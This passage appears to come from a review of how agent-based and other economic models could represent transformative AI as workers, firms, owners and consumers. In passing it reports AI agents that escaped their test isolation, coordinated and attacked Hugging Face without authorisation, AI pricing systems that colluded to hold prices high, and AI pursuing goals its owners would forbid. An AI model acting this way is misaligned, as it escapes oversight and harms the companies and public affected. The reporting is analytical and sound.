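Economists have argued about closures since the 1960s. As Delpiazzo recounts in a doctoral thesis, Amartya Sen showed that a model with a fixed amount of investment cannot also employ everyone and pay workers and owners of capital exactly what they add to output. A neoclassical closure resolves this by letting investment adjust, and a Keynesian one by letting employment adjust. Of two other closures, one adjusts the division of income between wages and profits, and the other adjusts the government's budget.

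Wossnig uses the neoclassical closure, so the economy always produces as much as it can. Employment adjusts in Dosi and colleagues' model, including the more recent version in *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Households in Wossnig's model spend 85 per cent of their wages and 35 per cent of their income from capital, plus a little of their wealth. Suppose wages fall from 75 to 40 per cent of income and the rest goes to owners within the country. Spending out of income then falls from about 72 to 55 per cent of output. In Wossnig's model, investment rises to fill the 17-percentage-point gap. If investment instead stayed at its old level and production adjusted, output would have to fall by about 39 per cent. Households behave identically and the accounts balance in both cases. Neither figure is a forecast,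 since interest rates and government spending could also change.

The closure can reverse a result. When the foreign owner takes its rent home as goods, output falls in Wossnig's model because the economy invests less. In an economy short of demand, the same purchases would keep factories busy and raise output.

It also limits what the model can show about unemployment. Wossnig estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of workers would be unemployed if new tasks replaced many of the lost ones, and up to about half if none did. But the model calculates these figures after working out production, by treating part of the fall in wages as lost jobs, so lower spending by the unemployed never causes further job losses.

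Some evidence suggests that closures matter less for inequality between households. Adelman and Robinson (1987), in *Macroeconomic Adjustment and Income Distribution*, ran a model of Brazil and South Korea under several closures. The distribution of income among households barely changed, although the division between wages and profits changed a lot. This gives only limited support to Wossnig's findings on wealth, because most people in those economies lived mainly on income from work. Once most income comes from capital, the division between wages and profits largely determines which households are rich.

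Modellers can check for such effects by running a policy under more than one closure. In the model described in Open University's *Macro Closure*, the user chooses the closure by entering a number. Policy studies often neglect the choice of closure, but *The issue of macroeconomic closure revisited and extended* shows with numerical examples that it can significantly change their results.

### Why workers still receive 40 per cent

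Workers in Wossnig's model still receive about 40 per cent of output after machines take over 95 to 99 per cent of tasks, and about 60 per cent if automation also creates many new tasks for people. They keep these shares because machines are hard to substitute for workers, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 in both clusters. Robots and AI can replace each other more easily, with an elasticity of 1.2, but each still needs some human workers.

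The task equation from the section on production shows what happens to wages when the elasticity is 0.6 and machines can do 95 per cent of tasks:

| Machines per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 77% |

More machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If machines could do every task, labour's share in this equation would be zero, however many machines there were. Wossnig's 40 per cent result depends on some tasks still requiring people, so it would be a mistake to extend it to full automation.

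The government's finances depend on the same elasticity. When Wossnig ran the simpler version about 1,150 times with different combinations of eight settings, the elasticity explained almost all the variation in the government's net worth. Wossnig considers this a good reason to keep the elasticity within the range that past data support. But Growiec and colleagues define the arrival of transformative AI as the point at which the elasticity between AI and human cognitive work rises above 1. By that definition, Wossnig's results on which governments can pay their debts rest on an assumption that would no longer hold once transformative AI arrived.

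The wealth Gini depended mainly on how much returns differ between households and how long those differences last. The settings for tax avoidance and capital flight mattered much less, although Wossnig could estimate their effects only roughly.

Wossnig also checked that the economy returns to a steady state after a disturbance. Between 89 and 98 per cent of any small disturbance to the capital stock remains after one period, so it gradually fades. At 98 per cent, half of it remains after 34 periods. In the fully automated economy that Korinek and Suh describe, the figure would be 118 per cent, because the stock of machines, including any extra ones, grows by 18 per cent a year. Wossnig's check covers only economies in which a shortage of workers eventually slows growth.

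Because the model treats all production as the work of one firm, it also cannot show machine-making being automated before consumer-goods production, or a company run almost entirely by AI driving a conventional company out of business. In the second case, the AI company would take all of its rival's revenue, which is far more than a licence fee. Wossnig considers competition between such firms the most important extension still to make. The K+S model already has firms that win customers from one another, but its households own nothing.

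### How far to trust the rankings

The model is meant to answer conditional questions, such as which tax would reach the AI rent if foreigners owned it, and Wossnig does not offer these figures as forecasts. In an appendix, Wossnig lists three findings as robust. The first is which taxes reach the rent. The second is that taxing AI could drive business abroad from a country where the AI companies are based, but is much less likely to do so in a country that imports their services. The third is that a foreign owner who keeps reinvesting the rent will gradually buy up the country's capital. Wossnig lists all the exact figures as fragile, and warns that the model's settings come from an economy that transformative AI might change beyond recognition.

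The ranking of taxes deserves the most confidence. It stayed the same when Wossnig varied the rent from 10 to 40 per cent of the cognitive cluster's value added. It should also hold under a different closure, because a deductible licence fee avoids corporate tax in both slumps and booms. The amount of revenue is less certain, since the owner could book its fees in a low-tax country. When Wossnig tested this by making the owner more mobile, revenue fell from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output and the owner's share of the capital rose from 34 to 48 per cent.

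Wossnig's advice on what to do with the revenue is less secure. Wossnig leans towards saving it in a public fund that buys shares, but accepts that paying it out to residents would reduce inequality sooner. In a model where investment absorbs all saving, the fund helps pay for new machines. In the K+S model, firms buy machines to meet higher expected sales or to replace outdated ones, and government saving gives them no reason to do either. Paying the revenue out to residents would raise sales and create jobs there.

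## AI systems as workers, firms and consumers

In the K+S model and Eurace, AI can only be a tool that improves a firm's machines or software, and every worker and consumer is a person. Representing an AI system that does a whole job, runs a company or spends money for its own purposes would require a new kind of agent.

Modellers use the term "AI agent" in two ways. In *EconAgent* (2023) and *AgentEconomist* (2026), it means a language model that plays a human household, so the simulated economy still consists of people. It can also mean an AI system that takes part in the economy as itself, for example by doing paid work or buying electricity. Only this second kind adds a new type of worker, producer or buyer, and it doesn't have to be simulated with a language model. A simulation could use a language model to play a pensioner and a two-line rule to represent an AI company.

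### Workers that firms can copy

Firms in the K+S model can hire only until everyone has a job. AI labour has no such limit. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, assume that each type of human worker is in fixed supply, but that firms can run as many copies of an AI system as they are willing to pay for. The number that an economy can run at once depends on its computers:

AI workers = computing power used to run them ÷ computing power each one needs

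The world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If half of that ran AI workers and each worker needed a fifth of a chip, there would be 50 million AI workers. Software that halved the computing power each worker needed would double that number without any new chips.

The figure of a fifth of a chip is invented, and the real one is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that companies like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could do only some of the tasks in a typical job. The trend in running costs is clearer. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by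 about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

To choose between a person and an AI, a firm has to compare the cost of finished work. Suppose it needs 100 market reports. A person earning £30 an hour takes two hours to write each one. An AI system uses £4 of computing power per attempt, and four attempts in five are good enough, so 100 good reports take 125 attempts. Someone on the same wage spends 20 minutes checking each attempt and rejects the failures.

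| For 100 good reports | A person writes them | AI writes them and a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 200 | 42 |
| Wages | £6,000 | £1,250 |
| Computing power | £0 | £500 |
| Total cost | £6,000 | £1,750 |

The AI costs £17.50 a report instead of £60, but most of that £17.50 pays for checking. If computing power became 13 times cheaper, a report would still cost about £12.90. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same pattern across the economy, because computing keeps getting cheaper while checking takes human time. If each check took an hour and a half, the firm would do better to hire a writer.

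The firm might also skip the checks. Unchecked reports cost £4 each, but a fifth of them are faulty. If a faulty report costs the firm £20 and its customers £100, the firm's average cost is £8, so not checking saves it money. The average cost to the firm and its customers together is £28, which is more than the cost of a checked report. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push firms towards unchecked AI for this reason. They also doubt that a second AI system could do the checking, because it may miss the same errors. A simulation that only counts reports would leave out the losses from faulty ones.

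The example assumes that the firm can buy all the computing power it wants at £4 an attempt. If chips are scarce, firms will bid up the price, and this firm would pay up to £38 an attempt before going back to human writers. Chip owners would then receive most of the saving. If chips are plentiful, the price stays at £4 and wages face downward pressure instead. Writers could compete with the AI only if the wage fell to about £3.20 an hour, or to about 24 pence after a 13-fold fall in computing costs. A model therefore needs a market for computing power to show what AI does to wages.

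Economists often argue that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because each side would specialise in what it does relatively well. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that this argument depends on the AI having something more valuable to do. If a firm can start another copy, giving a task to AI costs only as much as running that copy. People might still be employable at some wage, but it could be far too low to live on. Their work could even be worth less than the cost of managing someone so much slower than the AI systems around them.

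A modeller also has to keep AI workers out of the labour force. If someone added 50 million AI copies to the K+S labour force, the program would count the idle ones as unemployed, pay them benefits and have them buy consumer goods. The model should instead record a fee to whoever runs the AI, who then pays chip makers, power companies and staff.

### Firms that AI systems run

The K+S model replaces each firm that closes with one new firm, so an AI-run company could enter only after another firm had closed. But an AI system might start a company in an afternoon by renting computing power and filling every post with copies of itself. The model would then need to calculate the number of firms instead of holding it fixed.

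Imas and colleagues offer a theory of how large such companies would grow. Each person or AI system has some skill at productive tasks and a separate ability to coordinate with others. In their worked example, output per worker in a firm with m workers is:

skill × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone informed and working towards the same goal, and it depends on c, the firm's average coordination. Output per worker peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 workers:

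| Coordination (c) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Skill does not appear in the formula for a firm's best size, so AI that is better at coding makes a firm more productive but no larger. Large firms become worthwhile when AI gets better at coordinating. Imas and colleagues think AI could eventually pass the threshold of 1, because copies of one system can share everything they know and need not have careers to protect.

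One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder working alone produces little because they write poorly, but a team of three coders and three writers produces nearly three times as much per person as a team of six coders. Such teams can outperform an AI that is better than the average person working alone. When such an AI arrives, all fourteen people keep their jobs, although the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 (where 1 is the cost of running one copy of the AI). If the AI becomes better than everyone at both coding and writing, their wages fall to 0.39. If its coordination instead rises above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the large market, while human and mixed firms survive in a small niche market.

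Jobs can disappear gradually or all at once in a version of Imas and colleagues' model where people will not work for less than the cost of an AI copy. As AI skill improves, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its coders and writers. If AI coordination improves instead, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms can undercut firms with human workers and all twelve lose their jobs together. The K+S model would spread such a collapse over many periods, because its customers move only gradually to cheaper firms.

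AI agents still seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who in September 2026 attributed less than 10 per cent of recent AI breakthroughs to agents working together and the rest to single agents working on a problem for longer. Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, and take customers' demand as given. Their model therefore cannot show what happens to sales when the twelve specialists lose their wages, an effect that the K+S model captures well.

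### What cheap entry does to prices and errors

The two models also differ on what a giant firm would charge. In the K+S model, a firm raises its mark-up as it gains customers, and higher mark-ups mean fewer jobs. In Imas and colleagues' model, a giant firm only breaks even, because a new firm would enter if there were any profit. Whether a giant AI firm would pass its savings on to customers therefore depends on how easily other firms could copy it. A rival might copy the software but be unable to get enough chips to run it.

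Having many firms may not guarantee competition. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which separate AI pricing systems learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and there is similar evidence from German petrol stations. The K+S mark-up rule cannot produce this behaviour, because each firm adjusts its mark-up only in response to changes in its own market share.

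If many firms run copies of the same AI, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 200 firms typically misjudges demand by 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error for the whole industry is only 0.7 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two firms' errors, it is 7 per cent. Hadfield and Koh give as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. Agent-based models can represent shared errors easily, but the modeller has to record which firms use which AI.

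The K+S accounts also do not record who pays for a new firm's machines. This omission matters little when a few firms close each period, but if entry were cheap enough for a million AI start-ups, their machines would add a great deal of wealth that no one had paid for. In a stock-flow consistent model, each start-up would need an investor or a lender, and the supply of finance would limit how many could enter.

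### Goals and legal standing

A human-owned firm in an economic model normally tries to make money for its owners. Hadfield and Koh explain why an AI-run firm might not. They compare training an AI system to writing a contract, because neither a contract nor a description of what an AI should do can cover every situation. Developers therefore cannot be sure what goal the AI has learned. An AI told to make $1 million from an online shop may do so by means its owner would have forbidden, or may not make the money at all.

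Imas and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents taking cybersecurity tests were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. They exchanged 70,000 messages, based partly on false beliefs about how the tests were scored, and 700 of them launched an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Because the agents were able to coordinate but did so on something other than their assigned work, a modeller should treat skill, coordination and loyalty to the owner as separate settings.

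Someone also has to be responsible for an AI firm's debts. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have no equivalent of the registration that lets people and companies sue and be sued. They discuss two possible solutions that would produce different balance sheets.

The law could require every AI agent to have a registered human or corporate owner who is liable for everything it does. In a model, the AI firm's assets and debts would then belong to the owner, and a bad decision by the AI could bankrupt a household. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely makes people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. As owners give their AI agents more general instructions, they will foresee less of what the agents do.

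The law could instead make an AI system a legal person, as it does with corporations, and give it assets that a court could seize. Creditors could then recover only what the AI owned. Corporations ultimately have human shareholders, but an AI with legal personhood might have none. Its profits would stay in its own account until it spent them, lost them or paid them in tax. Neither the K+S model nor Eurace has a rule for what such an owner would buy.

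### Three kinds of AI spending

An AI system can buy things for a human owner, buy what it needs to do its job, or spend money on goals of its own.

When an AI assistant orders someone's groceries, the purchase is still ordinary household consumption, but the way of choosing changes. AI assistants could compare every price, which consumers in the K+S model cannot, so a modeller would have to let customers switch sellers faster. Hadfield and Koh add that assistants will sometimes misunderstand what people want. Independent mistakes largely cancel out in a big market, but if millions of assistants favour the same marketplace, prices will no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which assistants' imperfect choices lead sellers to cut prices by enough to leave consumers better off.

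Purchases of inputs are easy to count twice. Suppose an AI bookkeeping firm sells £100 of services to households. It buys £40 of computing power from a data centre, which buys £10 of electricity. Total sales are £150, but GDP is £100, because the £100 already includes the computing power and electricity. If the data centre buys chips that last several years, they count as investment and add to GDP. These rules are already hard to apply. Epoch AI calculates that official figures have understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States.

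Now suppose the AI that runs the bookkeeping firm also owns it, and spends the firm's remaining £60 on computing power for a project of its own, which it never sells. GDP is still £100 if this spending counts as a business input, but £160 if it counts as final spending, like a household's, even though the data centre supplies the same amount of computing power either way. Modellers who include self-owned AI therefore have to state which definition of output they use, and should report household consumption separately.

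Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, avoids the problem by treating people and machines alike. Each kind of entity supplies work and "absorbs" part of total output to maintain itself, improve or multiply. For people, absorption includes food and education. For machines, it includes electricity and new hardware. The basic accounting rule is:

output = absorption by people + absorption by machines

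If machines produce little, each one takes resources that could have supported people. More productive machines add more to output than they use, so people and machines can increase together, at least until land or energy runs short. The split between people and machines then depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain a larger share by owning property, and by working more productively and saving more patiently than people do. They could also take resources without paying, as computer viruses already do. Machines would not need to be conscious to do any of this. Korinek concludes that an economy made up entirely of machines is possible.

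Such a shift could go unnoticed in the K+S model. In the earlier example where owners' spending replaced the missing demand, 40 per cent of consumer goods went to the owners. Output and employment would be the same if those owners were AI systems. But AI systems would probably buy electricity and chips rather than clothes and furniture, so they would compete with households for only some things. Korinek expects the price of what machines need to fall faster than the price of what people need. The K+S model cannot represent this because it has one consumer good and no energy market.

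Human consumption could also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either consumer goods or more AI. Some machines copy themselves slightly faster than the rest, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the fast copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. A small advantage is enough. If the fast copiers start as one machine in a thousand and make 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others, they make up about a tenth of all machines after 50 generations and 93 per cent after 100. The result depends on nobody finding a better way to detect them, and a modeller could test how good detection has to be to prevent the takeover.

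It is not yet known whether AI systems would spend money on themselves. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents needed energy to keep running but had no instructions to trade or make a profit. The agents produced goods, exchanged resources, supported one another temporarily and negotiated over opportunities. This suggests that having to secure one's own upkeep can lead to economic behaviour. But the researchers imposed that requirement, and an AI system does not face it when a company pays for its electricity.

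### Does economics assume that consumers are human?

Kulveit thinks most economic work on advanced AI starts from the wrong variables, because economists chose them for an economy of people. One hidden assumption is that all production ultimately serves human consumers. Firms pursue profit, but the profit goes to people who spend it. If AI systems own capital and have goals, that assumption fails, and Kulveit argues that their spending should count as consumption.

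Kulveit also questions economists' usual assumption that what people want is given. Parents can often change what a five-year-old wants by explaining the consequences or suggesting something new, and much more capable AI systems might have similar influence over adults. Household demand would then partly reflect the AI systems' goals. He asks economists to state whether AI systems in their models are agents, whether they own capital, how they consume, and what kind of government the model assumes.

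One economist who replied agreed with almost all of this and blamed academic publishing, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, so small changes to standard models are much easier to publish. Another, more sceptical respondent asked for an example of a conclusion that fails once AI systems can consume, and pointed out that predictions of explosive growth or a falling labour share do not seem to depend on whether they can.

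The sceptical reply is right about those two predictions. Machines that build machines can raise output quickly no matter who receives it, and wages become a small share of income whether the rest goes to shareholders or to AI systems. But predictions about living standards depend on who owns the capital. If every owner in the model is human, a tenfold rise in output has to make some people richer, and a government can tax their gains and redistribute them. If AI systems own the capital, human consumption can stay flat while output grows tenfold.

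Some economists have considered this possibility, and Korinek's framework explicitly includes it. Growiec and colleagues found that incomes within a country would be distributed in the same way whether an AI system belonged to a foreign owner or to nobody, so Wossnig's foreign owner could also represent a system that belongs to nobody. Existing models may therefore need fewer changes than Kulveit's criticism suggests, as long as their users specify who the owner is and what it does with the money.

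### Two models with AI agents

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, compare five versions of an economy based on Chinese data. In one, people work without AI. In two others, AI helps people produce more, and in the remaining two, AI systems produce independently. One version of each pair also includes network effects, which make AI systems more useful as their number grows.

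In Qian and Liu's model, output after 20 years is about 23 per cent higher when AI assists people than it is without AI. With the published settings, output is already about 22 per cent higher at the start, because Qian and Liu assign 15 per cent of the capital stock to AI and base its benefit on an experiment with a coding assistant. AI's improvement over the next two decades adds less than two percentage points. Network effects, which Qian and Liu call "key accelerators", add less than 1 per cent to output.

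They also find that independent AI producers bring much faster growth, but this follows from how they set AI's efficiency. They fit the human part of the model to China's GDP in 2010, then attribute the roughly 40 per cent of 2019 GDP that this part cannot explain to 100 million AI agents. No such agents existed in 2019, so AI's efficiency in the model reflects a decade of ordinary Chinese growth.

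Qian and Liu call their model agent-based, but it consists of equations for the whole economy and treats all AI systems as identical. The number of AI systems rises by 5 million a year regardless of the resources needed to run them, and the total stock of resources is fixed, so AI cannot build more computers. The model has no prices, money or owners, and it assumes there is demand for everything the economy produces. It therefore cannot show whether firms would choose to hire AI, or who would benefit if they did.

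*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models how money moves between people and AI systems that trade with one another. Each trader divides its spending in proportions that stay the same over time. A trader keeps the money it spends on its own products, but money it spends on another trader's products returns only if that trader buys something back. Each trader tries to maximize its average benefit per period over the very long run.

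Suppose Ann gets a benefit of 1 from each pound she spends on her own products and 1.5 from each pound she spends on an AI's, and the AI spends all its money on hers. If Ann buys only her own products, she eventually holds all the money, so with £1 in the economy her benefit is 1 per period. If she buys only from the AI, she holds half the money on average and her benefit is 0.75, so she is better off buying her own products even though the AI's are better. The two start trading only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per pound from the other's products as from its own.

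With two powerful AI systems and two people, all trade between the groups stops. The AI systems offer every buyer more for its money than people do, so the AI systems buy only from each other. Money that people spend on AI then never returns to them, so people stop buying from AI too. This is why Cai and colleagues say that superintelligence may be useless to people.

Unlike the K+S model, this model includes AI systems that hold money and choose what to buy. It also shows that people's access to AI services could depend on whether AI systems, or their owners, buy anything from people. But its traders cannot cut their prices. In a real market, people who were short of money would accept less for their work and products, and an AI system might then find something worth buying. The model also measures only very long-run outcomes, so it leaves out any benefit that people get from AI while they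 are spending their savings.

The total amount of money in the model is fixed, and no person owns an AI system or receives its profits. If people owned the AI systems, money spent on AI could return to households as dividends, even if the systems never bought anything from a person. A tax on AI profits that paid for a basic income would have the same effect. Trade therefore breaks down completely only if AI systems keep their own earnings, pay no tax and would not buy anything from people at any price.

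## Decision rules and validation outside past experience

Every agent in a model, whether it stands for a person, a company or an AI system, needs a rule for making decisions. Modellers can check these rules against past economic data, but the results are much weaker evidence of how the rules would perform in an economy unlike any in the data. Some rules fail simply because the economy speeds up.

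### How these models earn trust

Dosi and colleagues start by taking the K+S model's rules from evidence about real firms. Surveys show that European firms mostly set prices by adding a mark-up to cost, for example, so firms in the model do the same. New firms start out smaller than established ones because real ones do. Dosi and colleagues then run the whole model and compare the results with stylised facts, the broad regularities that economists have found in past data. The simulations reproduce many of them at once:

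- Output keeps growing, with irregular booms and slumps.
- Investment rises and falls more than output, and consumption less.
- Employment and productivity rise in booms, while unemployment and mark-ups fall.
- Prices are below their trend in booms, although inflation is higher.
- Very large booms and slumps are more common than a bell curve would imply.
- Firms' sizes are highly unequal, and some firms stay more productive than others for years.
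- Firms invest in bursts, so in any period some buy hardly any machines while others expand rapidly.

The program has no instructions to produce any of these patterns. Matching one pattern would prove little, since many models can generate irregular growth, but few models match all the patterns together.

However, the comparison is mostly about direction. The model passes on investment because investment varies more than output, whatever the exact ratio, which is 5.8 in the simulations. Dosi and colleagues also found that most of the facts about firms hold over a wide range of settings. This is reassuring about the model's structure, but it means these facts cannot show which settings are right. For example, versions of the model that grow by 2 and by 3 per cent a period can pass equally well.

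A stricter method sets each rule from records of individual decisions, without looking at the outcome the model should explain. Farmer describes a model of the Washington, DC, housing market built this way from census data, mortgage records and property listings. The modellers ran the simulation from 1997 to 2010 and compared nine features of the market with what had happened. The model produced a housing bubble, though it peaked too early and slightly too high. Even this test relied on history, because the modellers supplied the actual lending conditions, interest rates and migration for those years.

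### Expecting last period's demand

Firms in the K+S model, which expect the same demand as last period, aim to hold 10 per cent extra in stock:

production = 1.1 × last period's demand − goods already in stock

Suppose customers wanted 100 units last period and a firm has 10 left over. It makes 100 more, so it has 110 to sell. That is enough if customers now want 105, but 10 too few if they want 120. When demand is growing, a firm can therefore supply at most 1.1 times last period's demand, however good its machines are.

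Using last period's demand as the forecast hardly matters in the main version of the model, which grows by about 2.5 per cent a period. Dosi and colleagues tried more sophisticated forecasts and found that they made no significant difference to growth or stability. But last period's demand is close to the correct forecast when growth is slow, so this result doesn't show whether better forecasts would matter when growth is fast.

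When growth is fast, firms also hire too few people. Better machines let them make last period's output with fewer workers, and people without jobs have less to spend. If productivity and wages grow at a steady rate g above 10 per cent, the forecasting error has the same effect as a higher mark-up, and (1 + m) in the employment formula from the section on wages and spending becomes (1 + m)(1 + g)/1.1. The table uses a mark-up of 20 per cent, a benefit of 40 per cent of the wage and a labour force in which 10 per cent make machines. It assumes that firms have enough machines and that households do not carry unspent money into the next period.

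| Growth per period | Demand that firms cannot meet | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 87% |
| 15% | 4% | 80% |
| 20% | 8% | 75% |
| 50% | 27% | 54% |
| 100% | 45% | 39% |

At 50 per cent growth, 46 per cent of the labour force in the model is unemployed. Firms that sell out every period and never change their forecasts account for 33 percentage points of that unemployment, though a user studying AI would probably blame automation. Real shopkeepers would order more, so neither the shortages nor the unemployment in the model is a forecast of what fast growth would do.

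Small details of the rule can matter greatly. Firms in the model base supply on how much customers wanted, including orders the firms could not fill. If they used their sales instead, supply could grow by only 10 per cent a period. With demand growing by 20 per cent a period, the unmet share of demand would then reach 58 per cent after ten periods instead of staying at 8 per cent.

Some newer versions of the model let firms choose among forecasting rules. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* examines a version with five rules, two of which follow recent trends. The weak trend rule adds 0.4 times the latest increase to last period's demand, and the strong one adds 1.3 times the increase. A rule that suits rapid growth can cause a glut when growth stops. Suppose demand goes from 100 to 150 and then to 225, and firms keep 10 per cent extra stock. In the last of these periods,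 a firm that expects no change has 165 units to sell, a weak trend follower has 187 and a strong one has about 237, so only the strong trend follower can meet demand. But if demand then stays at 225, that firm will have about 355 units and be left with 130 of them.

With monthly periods, the original rule could keep up with demand that triples in a year. But a stock target of 10 per cent of one period's demand would then cover only three days, compared with more than five weeks for yearly periods, so firms would need a higher percentage to hold the same reserve.

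In the same study, in an economy growing by about 3 per cent a period, stock targets of 15 per cent or more led to higher unemployment and slightly lower growth than a target of 5 per cent.

### Would people keep the same rules?

A firm that keeps selling out is an example of a general problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that a new policy changes what people expect and therefore what they decide, so behaviour measured under the old policy may not continue under the new one. Transformative AI would change people's circumstances more than most policies do. Workers who lose a job today usually expect to find another. If they expected never to work again, they might save far more or stop looking for work, but households in the K+S model would still spend everything they receive.

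Besides the stable labour share, AI would break some of the other regularities that modellers use to check their models. Employment might no longer rise in booms, because firms could expand without hiring. New firms might not start small if an AI company could fill every post with copies of one system. A model of a fully automated economy that still reproduced all the regularities would probably be wrong. They remain a fair test of the model's starting point, before AI has changed much.

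Simple rules may survive such changes better than complicated ones because they depend less on the past. If demand grows by 50 per cent a period, a firm that expects last period's demand to repeat will forecast two-thirds of actual demand, while one that averages the last ten periods will forecast only a fifth. Farmer adds that rules such as "imitate the best" and trial and error adjust to new conditions by themselves. This defence applies to only part of the K+S model. Its machine makers copy one another's technology, but its consumer-goods firms never raise their stock targets in response to a shortage.

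Farmer's preferred answer to Lucas's critique is to let simulated agents learn. The modeller trains them under the old conditions, trains them again under the new ones and assumes that people would change their behaviour in the same way. Farmer acknowledges that there are many learning methods and nobody knows which best matches real people. A fast transition adds another difficulty, because a simulated household can go through full automation thousands of times before it settles on a savings rule, while a real household would go through it once and make mistakes along the way.

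A model can also be useful without predicting anything. Farmer describes a simple financial market with one bank and one investment fund, in which the bank borrows more when prices have been calm and less when they have been volatile. Regulators recommended this kind of caution before the 2008 crisis, but in the simulation it makes share prices rise slowly and then crash about every ten years, even with no outside shocks. The model doesn't predict when the next crash will come, but it shows how careful behaviour by each bank can make the whole market unstable. An agent-based model could similarly show how layoffs at one firm reduce sales at others, without predicting how many people AI will put out of work.

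But explanations also depend on decision rules. When Farmer and a colleague presented the financial model, a critic pointed out that the crashes would disappear if the bank correctly anticipated them. Farmer replied that few investors saw 2008 coming. He could draw on evidence of how people behaved in a real crisis, but a modeller of transformative AI has no such evidence.

Equilibrium models have the same difficulty. They assume that people adjust sensibly to new conditions, but their parameters also come from limited past data. Farmer reports that the standard economic series used to fit these models contain only about 500 bytes of information, while a typical central-bank model has at least 40 parameters. Many of these models also assume that people understand how the economy works. Farmer compares this with expecting perfect play in chess because people can master noughts and crosses.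 The assumption would be especially doubtful in a new kind of economy that nobody had yet had time to understand. Still, these weaknesses do not make a fixed rule of thumb more accurate.

The best evidence that a simulation can work in unfamiliar conditions comes from the Covid pandemic. In May 2020, Farmer's team predicted that British GDP would be 21.5 per cent lower in the second quarter, and the actual figure was 22.1 per cent. They had no earlier pandemic to learn from, so they used as few adjustable parameters as possible. The model relied mostly on facts about production, such as which supplies a steel mill cannot do without and how much stock each industry holds.

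Those facts stayed true during a lockdown that lasted a few months. Transformative AI would change them, because it alters what firms need for production. Farmer also says that the Covid model was barely agent-based, because nobody in it made decisions. The model's success is a reason to build on physical and technical constraints that will last, such as how long a chip factory takes to build, and to rely less on assumptions about behaviour.

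### The path and the long-run average

Dosi and colleagues judge policies mainly by averages over long runs, which can hide a crisis. Average unemployment of 10.7 per cent over 600 periods could mean that unemployment was always close to that level, or that it was 10 per cent for 590 periods and 50 per cent for ten. If AI transformed the economy within ten periods, a policy's effects in those periods would matter most.

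*Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* tracks the simulated economy over time instead. It varies twelve settings one at a time, with six values for each, and records unemployment, GDP growth and one firm's market share at every tenth step from step 101 to step 591. The program repeats each simulation until it has estimated the average path of each measure to within a chosen margin, which is half a percentage point for unemployment. This took between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs on average, depending on the setting and the measure, whereas exploratory studies often use 50 or 100.

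Six values make 15 pairs to compare. The table shows how many pairs differed significantly at the last recorded step.

| Setting varied | Unemployment | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital that banks must hold | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Tax rate | 15 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Stock target | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| How strongly firms favour the most accurate forecasting rule | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Growth was nearly the same at each tax rate, but the unemployment paths separated early and stayed apart. The tax rate would seem hardly to matter if growth were the only measure. Higher taxes raised unemployment here, but not in Dosi and colleagues' experiments, which raised benefits along with taxes.

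The settings that control how firms switch between forecasting rules had almost no effect, possibly because limits on credit force firms to cut production and investment before differences in their forecasts can matter. This result may not hold in simulations of rapid automation. All five rules give similar forecasts in an economy growing by 3 per cent a period, but their forecasts differ widely at 50 per cent.

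The study also discards the first 100 steps to let the economy settle, and keeps each setting fixed throughout a run. A study of automation would need to introduce AI after the economy had settled and record what happened immediately afterwards. It should also report the spread between runs, since an average path can look smooth even when every run contains a crisis at a different time. Repeating the simulation thousands of times makes the model's average very precise, but does not make the model more realistic.

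### Language models as simulated people

Some researchers hope to avoid hand-written rules by letting a language model decide what each household does. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 households over 20 years. Each household has a name, an age and an occupation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini decides how willing the household is to work and how much it spends.

Liu and colleagues find that the simulation reproduces two well-known regularities. Wages rise more slowly when unemployment is high, with a correlation of −0.52, and unemployment falls when output grows faster. None of the other models they tried, including two older rule-based ones, reproduced both. Results were similar with 300 households.

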